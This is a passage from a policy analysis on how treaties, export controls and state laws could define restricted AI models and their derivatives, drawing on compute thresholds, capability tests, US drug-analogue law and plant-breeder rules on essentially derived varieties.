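A fixed compute threshold lets more through each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, matching P would become cheaper as follows:

| Years after P | FLOP needed to match P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
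| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ |

After a little over two years, a developer could match P without reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and after a little over four, it could do so under MIRI's cap. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets the technical body lower the caps. Without the research restrictions, they warn, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. The arithmetic supports MIRI's position for as long as the trend lasts, though opponents would say that a treaty asks too much if it must police research to keep its thresholds valid.

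A fixed capability threshold will cover more and more models over time. P may be the best model in the world when the agreement takes effect, but models as good as P will soon be common, and some will be free to download. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Both estimates come from general benchmarks, and open models may lag by more or less on the abilities that worry governments.

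If open models lag by three months, a threshold fixed at P's level starts to cover freely available models after about that long. Enforcing it then means pursuing everyone who has downloaded one. A clause like the American one avoids this by lifting the control on P once an open model catches up, but the control may then be very short. The bureau gave exporters four months to prepare to comply with its rule, so an open model could have matched P before the control had any practical effect. With a lag of a year, the control would at least allow some time to develop defences.

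The bureau thought it pointless to control a closed model when an equally good one was public. MIRI disagrees because it wants nobody to build sufficiently capable models at all. It would see the arrival of dangerous open models as a failure of the policy, not a reason to relax it.

### The precedent in drug law

American drug law has dealt with a similar problem since 1986. Chemists could alter a banned drug slightly and sell a new substance that wasn't on the government's list. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act responded by treating an "analogue" as a banned drug if the seller intends people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), whose text FindLaw reproduces, the government accepted for that case that it had to prove two things:

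- The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug.
- Its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar to or greater than a listed drug's, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

"Or greater than" makes the effect test one-sided, which is what a rule on AI models needs too.

Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, and sold some with labels saying they were not for human consumption or contained no analogues of certain drugs. A jury convicted him on nine counts. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden had to know he was distributing a substance with effects like those of such drugs, and intend people to consume it, but not that he had to know it was a controlled substance.

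The Supreme Court held that this instruction was incomplete and sent the case back to the appeals court. The government can prove the necessary knowledge by showing that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was. It can also do so by showing that he knew the specific analogue he was dealing with, including the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) reported that the ruling could make convictions harder to get.

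"Substantially similar" has drawn repeated complaints that it is too vague for a criminal law. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to the drug AET, after chemists disagreed about whether its structure resembled that of listed drugs. Appeals courts have generally rejected such challenges. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued in a brief supporting McFadden that courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity, partly because scientists had no agreed test. McFadden argued that the Supreme Court should adopt his reading to save the Act from being unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that the Act was unambiguous, and that requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness.

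The precedent gives only partial support to a rule about equal capability. The phrase "substantially similar" has survived in the courts for decades without a numerical threshold, which should reassure anyone drafting similar wording for AI models. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also set no number when it used the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities". But the two-part reading never bans a substance for its effect alone, since prosecutors could then argue that the ban covers strong coffee. H resembles P only in its effects, so a law based on this precedent would not restrict H.

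McFadden's case also shows that an agreement with a capability rule would have to announce the pass mark and describe the tasks to give developers fair warning. H's developer can know everything about H and still not know whether H is as good as P, because P's developer may keep P's scores private. If the agreement published the tasks themselves, developers could train on them and the scores would no longer measure capability. A neutral body could publish sample tasks, keep the real ones secret, and test a model whenever a developer asked. The US framework's offer to classify a model on request served much the same purpose.

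### Which of A to H the criterion reaches

The last two columns of the table are based on a literal reading of the EU and MIRI texts and leave out any special rules for people who modify existing models.

| Model | Scores no more than 5 points below P | EU presumption (above 10²⁵ FLOP) | MIRI's training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost certainly | Yes, through P's training | No, because quantising isn't training |
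| B | Probably, unless its developer narrowed it | Yes, through P's training | Yes, at 20 times the limit for existing models |
| C | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes, at 500 times that limit |
| D, E | Only if distillation worked well | Only if their own training was large enough | Only above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| F, G | Only if their developers had enough compute and skill | Only if their own training was large enough | Only above 10²⁴ FLOP |
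| H | Yes, given enough tasks | Only if its own training was large enough | Only above 10²⁴ FLOP |

In principle, only the capability test is certain to cover H, since H could have needed less compute than P. Whether that is a strength depends on the legal instrument. A treaty meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading should cover H, because H is as dangerous as P. P's licence can't cover H, since H's developer never agreed to its terms. An export control can cover H if the government has jurisdiction over it, but H's developer would then need an export licence because of somebody else's model, and might learn from a refusal that P exists.

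The criterion also covers D and E whenever they are capable enough to matter, without proof of where they came from. But regulators can no longer start from a suspect, because any sufficiently large model could be covered. They would have to test all such models or use compute to decide which ones to test.

By contrast, a weakened copy of P could fall outside the rule. If somebody fine-tuned P's weights until the model could do little except sort hospital records, it would score far below P. Leaving it uncontrolled is right if its other abilities are really gone, and improves on the rule about weights, which would control such a model forever. But fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it, and restoring a suppressed ability usually takes much less training than creating it. A drafter could therefore cover any model that reaches the bar after inspectors have given it a fixed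 amount of further training, for example 1 per cent of the compute used to train P. That would be 10²⁴ FLOP, which a large agency could manage for a few suspicious models but not for thousands.

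## How much change, and how many generations, end descent

An agreement that restricts models by their history, rather than by their capability, has to specify where descent ends. The earlier definition of weight reuse covered models made from P's weights "or the weights of another derivative". Under that definition, any model made from B's weights is a derivative, and so is any model made from that model's weights, however much training each developer adds.

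Merging spreads restricted status quickly. If every model were a merger of two others, each would have 2ⁿ ancestors n generations back. If an agreement restricted 1 per cent of original models and these ancestors were independent, the chance that a model had at least one restricted ancestor would be 1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ), or 15 per cent after four generations and 72 per cent after seven. Real family trees repeat the same few popular models, so the true figures would be lower.

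If the limit is too low, on the other hand, someone who stole P's weights could train them a little further and have an unrestricted model with all of P's abilities.

### Where existing rules put the line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties under the AI Act, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For P, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B's developer used 2 × 10²⁴, well below that threshold, while C's developer used 5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it.

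If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, and the original has systemic risk, the line drops to a third of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two companies could each fine-tune P with 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the one that didn't know P's total would become a provider. P's developer could prevent this by disclosing the total. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 per cent, so a company that reports 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used almost 3.8 × 10²⁵.

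Who makes the change also matters. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after starting its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If P's own developer had done the training that produced C, C would legally still be the same model as P.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, set fixed thresholds for when a fine-tuned copy would count as a new model. It applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Some of a developer's duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning would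 have become its developer.

The definition of a fine-tuned derivative also includes the $10 million condition. Read literally, it made a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. B's fine-tuning took 2 per cent of P's operations, so at the same price per operation it would have met the condition only if P had cost more than $500 million. The cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards could have produced a model in neither category, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

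Under an earlier draft of SB 1047, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model stopped being a derivative after fine-tuning with more than 25 per cent of the original's compute. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to make clear that "fine-tuning" included further training of the kind used to build a model. This is sensible because a developer can continue the original training without calling it fine-tuning.

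A percentage threshold and a fixed threshold diverge as models grow. For P, 25 per cent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. For a parent trained with 10²⁷ operations, 25 per cent is 2.5 × 10²⁶, while the fixed threshold is 3 per cent of the parent's total. The bill let a state agency set a new fixed threshold from 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two methods in its 2025 framework, but only for models built on published weights. Such models stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of N, the number of operations needed to match the best open model. (The rule's preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, which conflicts with the binding text.) Suppose N is 9 × 10²⁵ and a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a public model that took 9 × 10²⁵. The total is over the control threshold of 10²⁶, but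 the new model is exempt even if the company keeps its weights private. If the company adds 4 × 10²⁵ instead, the exemption does not apply. Heavy training therefore brings a model under control here, because the parent was not controlled.

When the parent was controlled, as P was, the framework had no such line. Later training added to the total, bringing B to 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and C to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

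California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and New York's amended RAISE Act both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer towards the frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ twice therefore has a frontier model, although no single run reached the threshold. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. If that company must count the original developer's run, any model it derives from a frontier model is a frontier model too.

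| Rule | Line for further training of P | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 3.3 × 10²⁵, a third of P's compute | The modifier becomes the provider, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of P's compute | The model is no longer a derivative |
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10²⁵, plus a cost above $10 million | The model is a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer |
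| 2025 US framework | None | The model stays controlled |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None | The total keeps rising |

### A new provider does not mean a free model

The European and Californian thresholds determine who has to evaluate a model, report incidents and keep records. C's developer would have to notify the Commission, which would presume that C has high-impact capabilities because P had them. Under the final text of SB 1047, C would also have stayed regulated, but a different company would have been responsible for it.

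An export control or treaty that ended control at the one-third figure would be using that figure for a purpose other than its original one. C, which has everything P learned plus 50 per cent more training, would be unrestricted, while B, the weaker model, would remain restricted.

The European Commission chose a third as the threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change the risks in ways the original provider can't reasonably foresee, so the modifier should have the duty to assess them. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. Above it, the ordinary documentation duties cover only the modification and its new training data, though providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

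### Five modifications of 30 per cent

Suppose five companies modify P one after another, each adding training worth 30 per cent of P's compute, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of them crosses the EU line of 3.3 × 10²⁵. Together they add 1.5 × 10²⁶, more than P's own training, and P's share of the total compute is

share = P's compute / (P's compute + added compute) = 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40 per cent

The guidelines compare each modification with "the original model" and have no provision for adding up the work of successive modifiers. If the original is the model each company received, the gap is wider, because each company could add 30 per cent of a growing total. After five rounds, the total would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times P's compute.

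The result is a heavily changed model that nobody has to assess as a whole. P's developer couldn't have foreseen it, and no modifier did enough to become a provider. The compute figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still find that one of the modifications was significant, but it would have to examine each one.

SB 1047 may have handled this better by accident. It defined a derivative as a copy "that has been fine-tuned" with a certain amount of computing, without specifying by whom. If the companies each used slightly less than 3 × 10²⁵, a court could have added their computing together and ruled that the result was a new covered model. But the bill defined a developer as a person who had done enough fine-tuning, and no single person had, so the new model might have had no developer.

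A drafter can close the gap by counting all training since P and requiring each modifier to pass the running total on with the weights. The second company in the example would then exceed the threshold, at 60 per cent, and become responsible for a model that was already half changed when the company received it. This burdens the company, but it is better placed than P's developer to test the model before release.

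If heavy training ends control, adding up the training across modifications has the opposite effect, because it would release P's descendants at the second company, after two modest modifications. A drafter should therefore use the total to decide who is responsible, but be much more reluctant to let it end a restriction.

### Whether compute measures what a model inherits

Training compute has one clear advantage as a measure of change, which is that developers record it anyway. The Commission also gives a technical reason for using a ratio. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

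C ≈ 6 × W × T

where W is the number of weights and T the number of training tokens. When somebody trains the same model further, W is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the ratio of compute is the ratio of tokens. Crossing the one-third line means training on about a third as much text as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

But the amount of new text poorly measures how much a model has changed in the ways that matter. Removing P's safeguards takes very little training and could make P far more dangerous to release. C's developer might use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it on Portuguese literature and barely change the knowledge of chemistry it got from P. Compute also doesn't measure how far each training step moved the weights.

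The EU's method of counting adds another distortion. For models with systemic risk, it includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. A company that uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to have P write practice problems and 5 × 10²⁴ to train on the best of them has used 3.5 × 10²⁵ in total, which is over the line. If it publishes the problems, the compute used to generate them needn't count, and an identical model falls far below the line.

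Compute works better as a measure of the head start that P's weights provide. C's developer began with a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and added half as much. A developer able to add 10²⁶ FLOP could have trained an equivalent of P from scratch, so P's weights are no longer what makes the new model possible. A rule therefore has a better reason to end descent when the added compute reaches 100 per cent of P's training compute than when it reaches a third. But the added compute doesn't make the new model any less capable, so an agreement could safely end descent there only if it also covered models by capability.

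### What tests find after heavy training and merging

Forensic tests don't provide a stopping point either, because they still detect descent well past the legal lines. The independence test linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma had passed the one-third line, and the training-order test worked on a model with about three times as many extra tokens.

These tests show whether a model descends from P, but not how much of P is left. The p-value measures evidence, and a tester can lower it by asking the same model more questions. The correlation in the training-order test weakens with further training, but it also depends on the kind of training and how badly it damaged the model. An inspector needs the modifier's records to show that the modifier used 28 per cent and not 38 per cent.

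Merging shows how misleading compute can be, because it involves no training at all. Suppose θ₀ is P's weights, and the two ingredients are fine-tuned versions, θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂. Their merger is

λ(θ₀ + Δ₁) + (1 − λ)(θ₀ + Δ₂) = θ₀ + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

All of θ₀ remains at any value of λ, and only the fine-tuning shrinks. This may help explain why Hu and colleagues' prompt-injection test detected most mergers of Llama-3-8B, if the other models in those mergers mostly shared its base.

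However, if the restricted model is itself a fine-tune, such as a public model that a laboratory has trained further on restricted data, the agreement is meant to protect Δ₁. A merger with λ = 0.1 keeps only a tenth of Δ₁. A test for the base model's weights would give the same result for that merger as for thousands of unrestricted models built on the same base, so the agreement would need a test for Δ₁, such as the marked records described earlier.

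Merging also complicates the running total. The Commission includes the compute used to train the merged models, but doesn't specify how to treat ancestors they share. If two merged models each used P's compute plus 2 per cent, a simple sum counts P's compute twice and gives 2.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The US framework, in its note on models that generate training data, specified that no operation should count twice. Applying that rule to merging gives 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is more sensible.

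### Counting generations

Instead of measuring change, a drafter could limit descent to a number of generations. This works badly for weights, because the number depends on how people divide up the training. If one company trains P further in a single long run, the resulting model is one generation from P, but if five companies do the same training in turn, the final model is five generations from P. The two models could be identical, yet under a limit of two generations only the first would be a derivative.

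The number of generations matters more when models learn from another model's outputs, because each student starts from different weights than its teacher and learns only what the teacher's answers reveal. The evidence of descent also weakens with each generation. If a government's evidence makes each link in a chain 80 per cent likely, and the links are independent, the whole chain is 64 per cent likely with two links, 51 per cent with three and 41 per cent with four, at which point the claim of descent is more likely false than true.

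New York's dropped distillation clause covered only direct students of a frontier model. The US framework counted teachers' compute through any number of generations, provided that each link passed the 10 per cent mark. Suppose P took at least 10²⁶ operations, and D and E each took 10²⁵. If D used P's text for 11 per cent of its training and E used D's text for 11 per cent of its own, E's total would be at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, the same as if both shares were 100 per cent. If both shares were 9 per cent, E's total would be 10²⁵, the same as if they were zero.

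That count left out the training of published teachers, so publishing the weights of any model in the chain also broke it. D's developer could have freed E from restriction by publishing D's weights, because E's total would then have excluded the training of both D and P.

### From Claude to Kimi to Cursor

A chain of this kind may already exist, though the evidence for its two links is very different. The evidence for the first is Anthropic's unverified allegation that Moonshot collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. Even if true, the allegation doesn't establish which of Moonshot's Kimi models, if any, were trained on those answers.

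The other link rests on the developer's admission. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. After a user pointed to signs that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor's staff confirmed it. Lee Robinson, who works there, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Moonshot said the use was authorised.

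Suppose an agreement restricted Claude, every model trained on its outputs, and everything made from those models, without limit. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, K2.5 would be a derivative. So would Composer 2, although Anysphere had permission to use K2.5 and no evident part in what Moonshot allegedly did. A rule meant to stop a Chinese company from copying an American model would restrict an American product. Models trained on published code that Composer 2 wrote would also be derivatives. To enforce the rule against Anysphere, the government would have to prove Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot, because Anysphere's admission covers only the link between K2.5 and Composer 2.

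A limit of one generation through outputs would not by itself settle the case of Composer 2, which is one output step from Claude, followed by further training of the same weights. Counting that training as another generation would be a mistake, because anyone could then free K2.5 from the restrictions by fine-tuning it for an afternoon. Composer 2 differs from such a fine-tune in the amount of training. If K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Anysphere added three times as much compute as K2.5 took, or nine times the EU threshold. A rule that ended descent when the added training exceeded the original's would then stop treating Composer 2 as a derivative of either K2.5 or Claude.

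A fixed compute threshold might give a different answer. If K2.5 took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is plausible for a model of its size, Anysphere added about 1.8 × 10²⁵, less than SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. An agreement that covered smaller models but used the same threshold would then still count Anysphere's model as a derivative of K2.5, even though the total training compute had quadrupled.

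### Whether C and E are derivatives

C should count as a derivative of P. Two-thirds of its training compute was spent training P, and C's developer could build on all of P's abilities. The developer did enough that the EU guidelines would make it responsible for testing C, but adding a responsible party doesn't justify lifting the restriction.

E is a harder case because a government would have to prove two steps of training on outputs between P and E, without any of P's weights to find in E. A limit of one output generation would exclude E and spare the many developers who train on text from models whose origins they can't know.

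That limit needs an exception for a company that makes D only to train E from it. The Commission's approach to a model's life offers suitable wording, as it treats work "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as one process. If D's developer trains E, or pays somebody else to, both steps should count as one generation. E would then be a derivative if the two developers worked together, but not if they worked independently, even if E were as capable as P.

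## Combining criteria into a rule that can be enforced

No single criterion in the earlier sections gives a good reason to restrict both B and H, and most of the evidence that D learned from P is in private records. A drafter therefore has to combine criteria and decide who loses when evidence is missing. Plant breeders' law has dealt with both problems since 1991.

### How plant law defines a derivative

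The breeder of a new plant variety can get an exclusive right to sell it for a number of years. The UPOV Convention, an international treaty, sets minimum terms for these rights. It has always let anyone use a protected variety to breed another one.

This left breeders of flowers and fruit exposed, as Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020), in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?*, explain. A competitor could find or induce a mutant of a protected flower, perhaps in a new colour, and sell it without paying the original breeder, who might have worked on it for 20 years. The 1991 revision of the treaty extended the original breeder's right to "essentially derived" varieties. Under Article 14(5), a variety is essentially derived from an initial variety if it meets three conditions:

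1. It is "predominantly derived" from the initial variety, or from another variety that is, and it retains the expression of the initial variety's essential characteristics.
2. It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
3. Apart from differences that result from the act of derivation, it conforms to the initial variety in its essential characteristics.

Anyone may still breed such a variety and get a separate right in it, but they need the original breeder's permission to sell it. Descent can run through any number of generations, but only the original breeder has a claim. If variety B comes from A and C comes from B, A's breeder has a claim over C and B's breeder doesn't. That claim ends when the right in A expires.

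UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023), which are guidance and don't bind governments, treat any variety with a single parent, such as a mutant, as predominantly derived from that parent. A variety with two parents counts only if it retains almost the whole genome of one of them. Breeders can achieve this by backcrossing, which means crossing the offspring with the same parent again. On average, without selection, the share of the genome that comes from that parent after n backcrosses is

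share = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

*Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024), a position paper from the European seed industry association Euroseeds, counts a variety as essentially derived if it has been backcrossed to the original variety at least twice. Two backcrosses give an average of 87.5 per cent of the original's genome, while one gives 75 per cent. A lettuce backcrossed five times to add a single resistance gene would have about 98 per cent, so it counts. Counting steps works reasonably well for plants because each backcross has a known average effect, but a round of fine-tuning can be of any length.

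### From genetic markers to a presumption

The breeder of the initial variety often doesn't know how a competitor made its plant, so breeders started using genetic markers, which are places in the DNA where varieties tend to differ. A laboratory compares two plants at many markers and calculates their similarity. A high score does not prove descent, because breeders who work separately with the same stock of plants and select for the same qualities can end up with very similar varieties. UPOV calls this convergent breeding. The same difficulty arises when two AI developers train on the same web pages.

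The seed industry uses a similarity threshold to decide who has the burden of proof. The International Seed Federation's guidelines on maize disputes (ISF, 2014) set the threshold at 91 per cent. Above it, the breeder of the later variety has to show that the variety was not essentially derived, and the parties should then look at breeding records and at how the plants perform. A score of 95 per cent is a "strong indication" of derivation, but not conclusive.

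A similarity threshold written into a rule may need to change when the method of measuring similarity changes. The 91 per cent threshold was previously 82 per cent, measured with an older type of marker. When the industry changed to a new type, the same pairs of plants generally scored as more similar. Experts compared 58 maize lines and 34 pairs of closely related lines with both types of marker, and found that 82 per cent on the old scale corresponded to 91 per cent on the new one. ISF recommended reviewing the threshold every five years and storing a set of reference lines so that laboratories could recalibrate it whenever the method changed.

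Thresholds also differ between crops. Slides from a UPOV (2013) seminar gave a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical, as the trigger for talks between lettuce breeders. They gave no threshold for cotton because its varieties are genetically diverse.

Euroseeds supports shifting the burden but warns against setting thresholds too low. An innocent breeder could still win in court, but only after spending time and money, and breeders might stop using competitors' plants altogether. *A Strategy to Establish Genetic Similarity (GS) Thresholds* (Nelson, 2026), presented for ISF at a UPOV meeting in June, likewise describes the threshold as a trigger for further steps, and the decision still depends on the pedigree.

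Thresholds also matter outside court. Maize breeders in the United States and France divide similarity scores into red, orange and green zones. According to Krieger and colleagues, they use the zones to avoid breeding plants too similar to a competitor's material.

### What courts did with the definition

Danziger, a flower breeder, owned a variety of gypsophila, the small white flower that florists add to bouquets. It claimed that a competitor, Astée Flowers, had derived a variety called Blancanieves from Danziger's variety by multiplying its chromosomes. According to *Essentially Derived Varieties* (Overdijk, 2013), a Dutch lawyer's summary of the case law, Danziger's laboratory tests put the similarity between the two varieties at 0.944 and 0.937, while Astée's put it at 0.822. If each test had used 240 genetic markers, the plants would have differed at about 13, 15 and 43 markers respectively.

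In December 2009 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled for Astée. It found that the marker method was open to objections and that 230 to 260 markers were too few to represent the genome. It also held that a derived variety may differ from the initial one only in one or a few inheritable characteristics. The official comparison had found differences in 17 of 21 characteristics. The court considered this too many for a derived variety, because nine of the differences concerned the shape of the plant and its flowers, which matters commercially in a cut flower.

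Two years earlier, a judge in The Hague had considered another gypsophila, Bambino, that Danziger also said came from its variety. The competitor pointed to at least nine clear differences in form, which the judge treated as irrelevant or insignificant. AIPH, an international growers' association, argues in its *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)* that inconsistent rulings in different countries made such cases too risky to bring.

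UPOV revised its guidance in October 2023 after four years of debate, according to Raad voor plantenrassen's *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties*. The Raad, the Dutch plant variety board, thinks the new text widens the initial breeder's protection. UPOV now interprets the treaty as setting no upper limit on the number of differences between a derived variety and the initial one, which is hard to reconcile with the Astée ruling. It also accepts that these differences can include essential characteristics. Under the new guidance, evidence from the initial breeder may also justify requiring the other breeder to prove that its variety is not essentially derived, for instance by producing its breeding history.

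The first condition still requires a derived variety to retain essential characteristics, and an English case turned on this requirement in March 2026. The University of California had irradiated cuttings descended from the Nadorcott mandarin to make the variety Tang Gold, which the supermarket Asda sold. Nadorcott fruit contains seeds if pollen from certain other citrus trees reaches the flowers, so growers cover the trees with nets or plant them far from other orchards. Tang Gold fruit has almost no seeds in any conditions. Asda did not dispute that Tang Gold was derived from Nadorcott, but Mellor (2026), in *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor*, ruled for Asda because seediness and viable pollen were essential characteristics of Nadorcott that Tang Gold had lost.

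Krieger, who works for a breeders' association, and his co-authors had criticised this reading six years earlier. Under it, a mutant in a new colour would not be covered, because colour is probably the most important characteristic of an ornamental flower, yet such mutants were a main reason for the 1991 revision. The first condition in the EU's regulation omits the words about retaining essential characteristics, and Mellor accepted that the result might be different under EU law. The owner of Nadorcott has said it will appeal, according to Kluwer Patents Blog's *Too Seedless to Infringe?*.

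### Where the parallel with models holds

Plant law combines a test of history with a test of what the descendant retains, and a rule about models could do the same. The rule would cover a model only if the model has the required link to P and reaches a pass mark close to P's score. This would exempt weakened copies of P, such as the tiny pruned model described earlier.

The mandarin case shows how the second half can go wrong. Suppose an agreement covered only models that retain P's "essential characteristics", and a court decided that refusing dangerous requests was one of them. Fine-tuning P to remove its safeguards would then produce a model outside the agreement, even though the agreement was meant to prevent that fine-tuning. The rule should name only the abilities that led the government to restrict P.

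The parallel with plant law is weaker in other respects. Euroseeds insists that a method of derivation must involve physical use of the initial variety, which fits A, B and C but not D. Plant breeding has no equivalent to training a model on another model's answers, so plant law has no precedent for distillation.

Evidence is also easier to get for plants than for AI models. A breeder can usually buy a competitor's plant and send a leaf to a laboratory. Nelson wants marker sets to be public, so that any breeder can do the calculation before starting work. A developer can't run the most reliable test of whether its own starting model descends from P, because P's weights are secret. A neutral body that holds P's weights, or a suitable part of them, would have to run the test for developers.

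The biggest difference is in the remedies. A breeder who wins a case can stop further sales or collect a payment, and winning a few years late seldom does the breeder much harm. But once D's weights are public, a later ruling can't undo the release. Plant breeders can therefore let people make derivatives freely and settle disputes afterwards, but a government that considers P dangerous can't safely do the same.

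### A screening test that triggers a question

The first part of the rule is an inexpensive test that a neutral body runs on many models by querying them. It can find derivatives of P that their developers would never declare, but it also flags unrelated models. In the earlier scan of 10,000 models, the test flagged 147 at a 1 per cent false positive rate, and about 100 of those had nothing to do with P. A flag should therefore only entitle the neutral body to ask a question. Qiu and colleagues also describe provenance tools as typically a first step before more expensive checks, such as manual review by experts.

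The neutral body can shorten the list by testing the flagged models' capabilities before it contacts anyone. Suppose that four-fifths of P's derivatives reach the pass mark but only one in twenty unrelated models does, and that unrelated models are equally likely to be flagged whether or not they reach it. Then 38 derivatives and about 5 unrelated models remain, so derivatives make up 88 per cent of the list instead of 32 per cent. The test drops derivatives that have lost the abilities at issue, or whose developers made them look weak. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because an unrelated model that answers like P is also more likely to be as capable as P.

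Choosing the threshold requires some of the work that plant breeders do. Nelson's steps include recruiting experts from the relevant countries, choosing representative varieties, agreeing on a simple calculation, and having outsiders check the threshold before anyone adopts it. For models, the representative set should include unrelated models that share P's training data and purpose, since those are falsely flagged most often. The neutral body should also keep copies of the set, as ISF recommended for maize, and recalibrate more often than every five years. Maldonado wants NIST to develop standards for forensic attribution of model extraction, and those standards could include a calibrated set of this kind.

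### Records or an inspector

A developer whose model is on the list would have to either disclose its training records or admit an inspector. This reduces false positives because the developer has the best evidence of how it made the model. For example, F's developer could show early copies of F, as Huawei could have done with Pangu.

The records should include:

- the starting weights, and several copies saved early in training
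- a list of the datasets, with the source of each
- any other models that supplied weights, answers or grades
- the total computing used, including the total passed on by earlier modifiers

To keep a developer from inventing these records after an accusation, the rule can require it to deposit a cryptographic hash of them when training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. The deposit reveals nothing about the contents. If anyone later questions the model, the inspector recalculates the hash from the records and checks that it matches the deposited one. A match shows that the developer didn't write the records in response to the accusation, though they could still have been false when it made them.

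Storing ten copies of a 5-terabyte model costs only about $1,000 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. The risk to trade secrets is a larger concern, but an inspector can limit it. To test for reuse of weights, the inspector could bring the necessary part of P to the developer's building, run the independence test there, and take away only the p-value.

The inspector would be less useful for D, because they couldn't tell from D's weights which model was its teacher. The dataset list could identify the teacher, but only if D's developer had been honest. When a model's weights are already public, the neutral body can test for reuse of P's weights without the developer's help.

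A duty to keep records is hardest on small developers, so it should apply only to models trained after the rule takes effect, and only above a certain amount of computing. The first limit has a precedent in plant law, where UPOV's guidance suggested that countries adopting the 1991 rules could exclude derived varieties that were already common knowledge.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

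Some developers won't say whether their model descends from a controlled one, because they have gone out of business, have lost the files or have something to hide. A presumption then determines whether their models are restricted. A model without records stays unrestricted if the government has to prove descent, and becomes restricted if the developer has to disprove it.

Suppose a fifth of the developers on the list can't or won't produce records. The table compares the two choices for the full list of 147 flagged models and for the shorter list left after the capability test.

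| List | Derivatives that escape if the government has the burden | Unrelated models restricted if the developer has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged models | about 10 | about 20 |
| Flagged models that reach the pass mark | about 8 | about 1 |

On the full list, the presumption would wrongly restrict two models for every derivative it caught. On the shorter list, it would catch about eight capable derivatives for every model it wrongly restricted. Shifting the burden of proof is therefore reasonable only after other evidence has narrowed the list.

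Another reason to shift the burden of proof is that one party may know the facts better. In the mandarin case, Mellor also considered a separate defence, that Nadorcott's owner had already had a reasonable opportunity to enforce its rights against growers. He was inclined to think Asda had to prove this, partly because Asda knew its own suppliers and the owner could find it practically impossible to trace them all. Similarly, a model's developer knows what data it trained on, and others could find that hard to trace.

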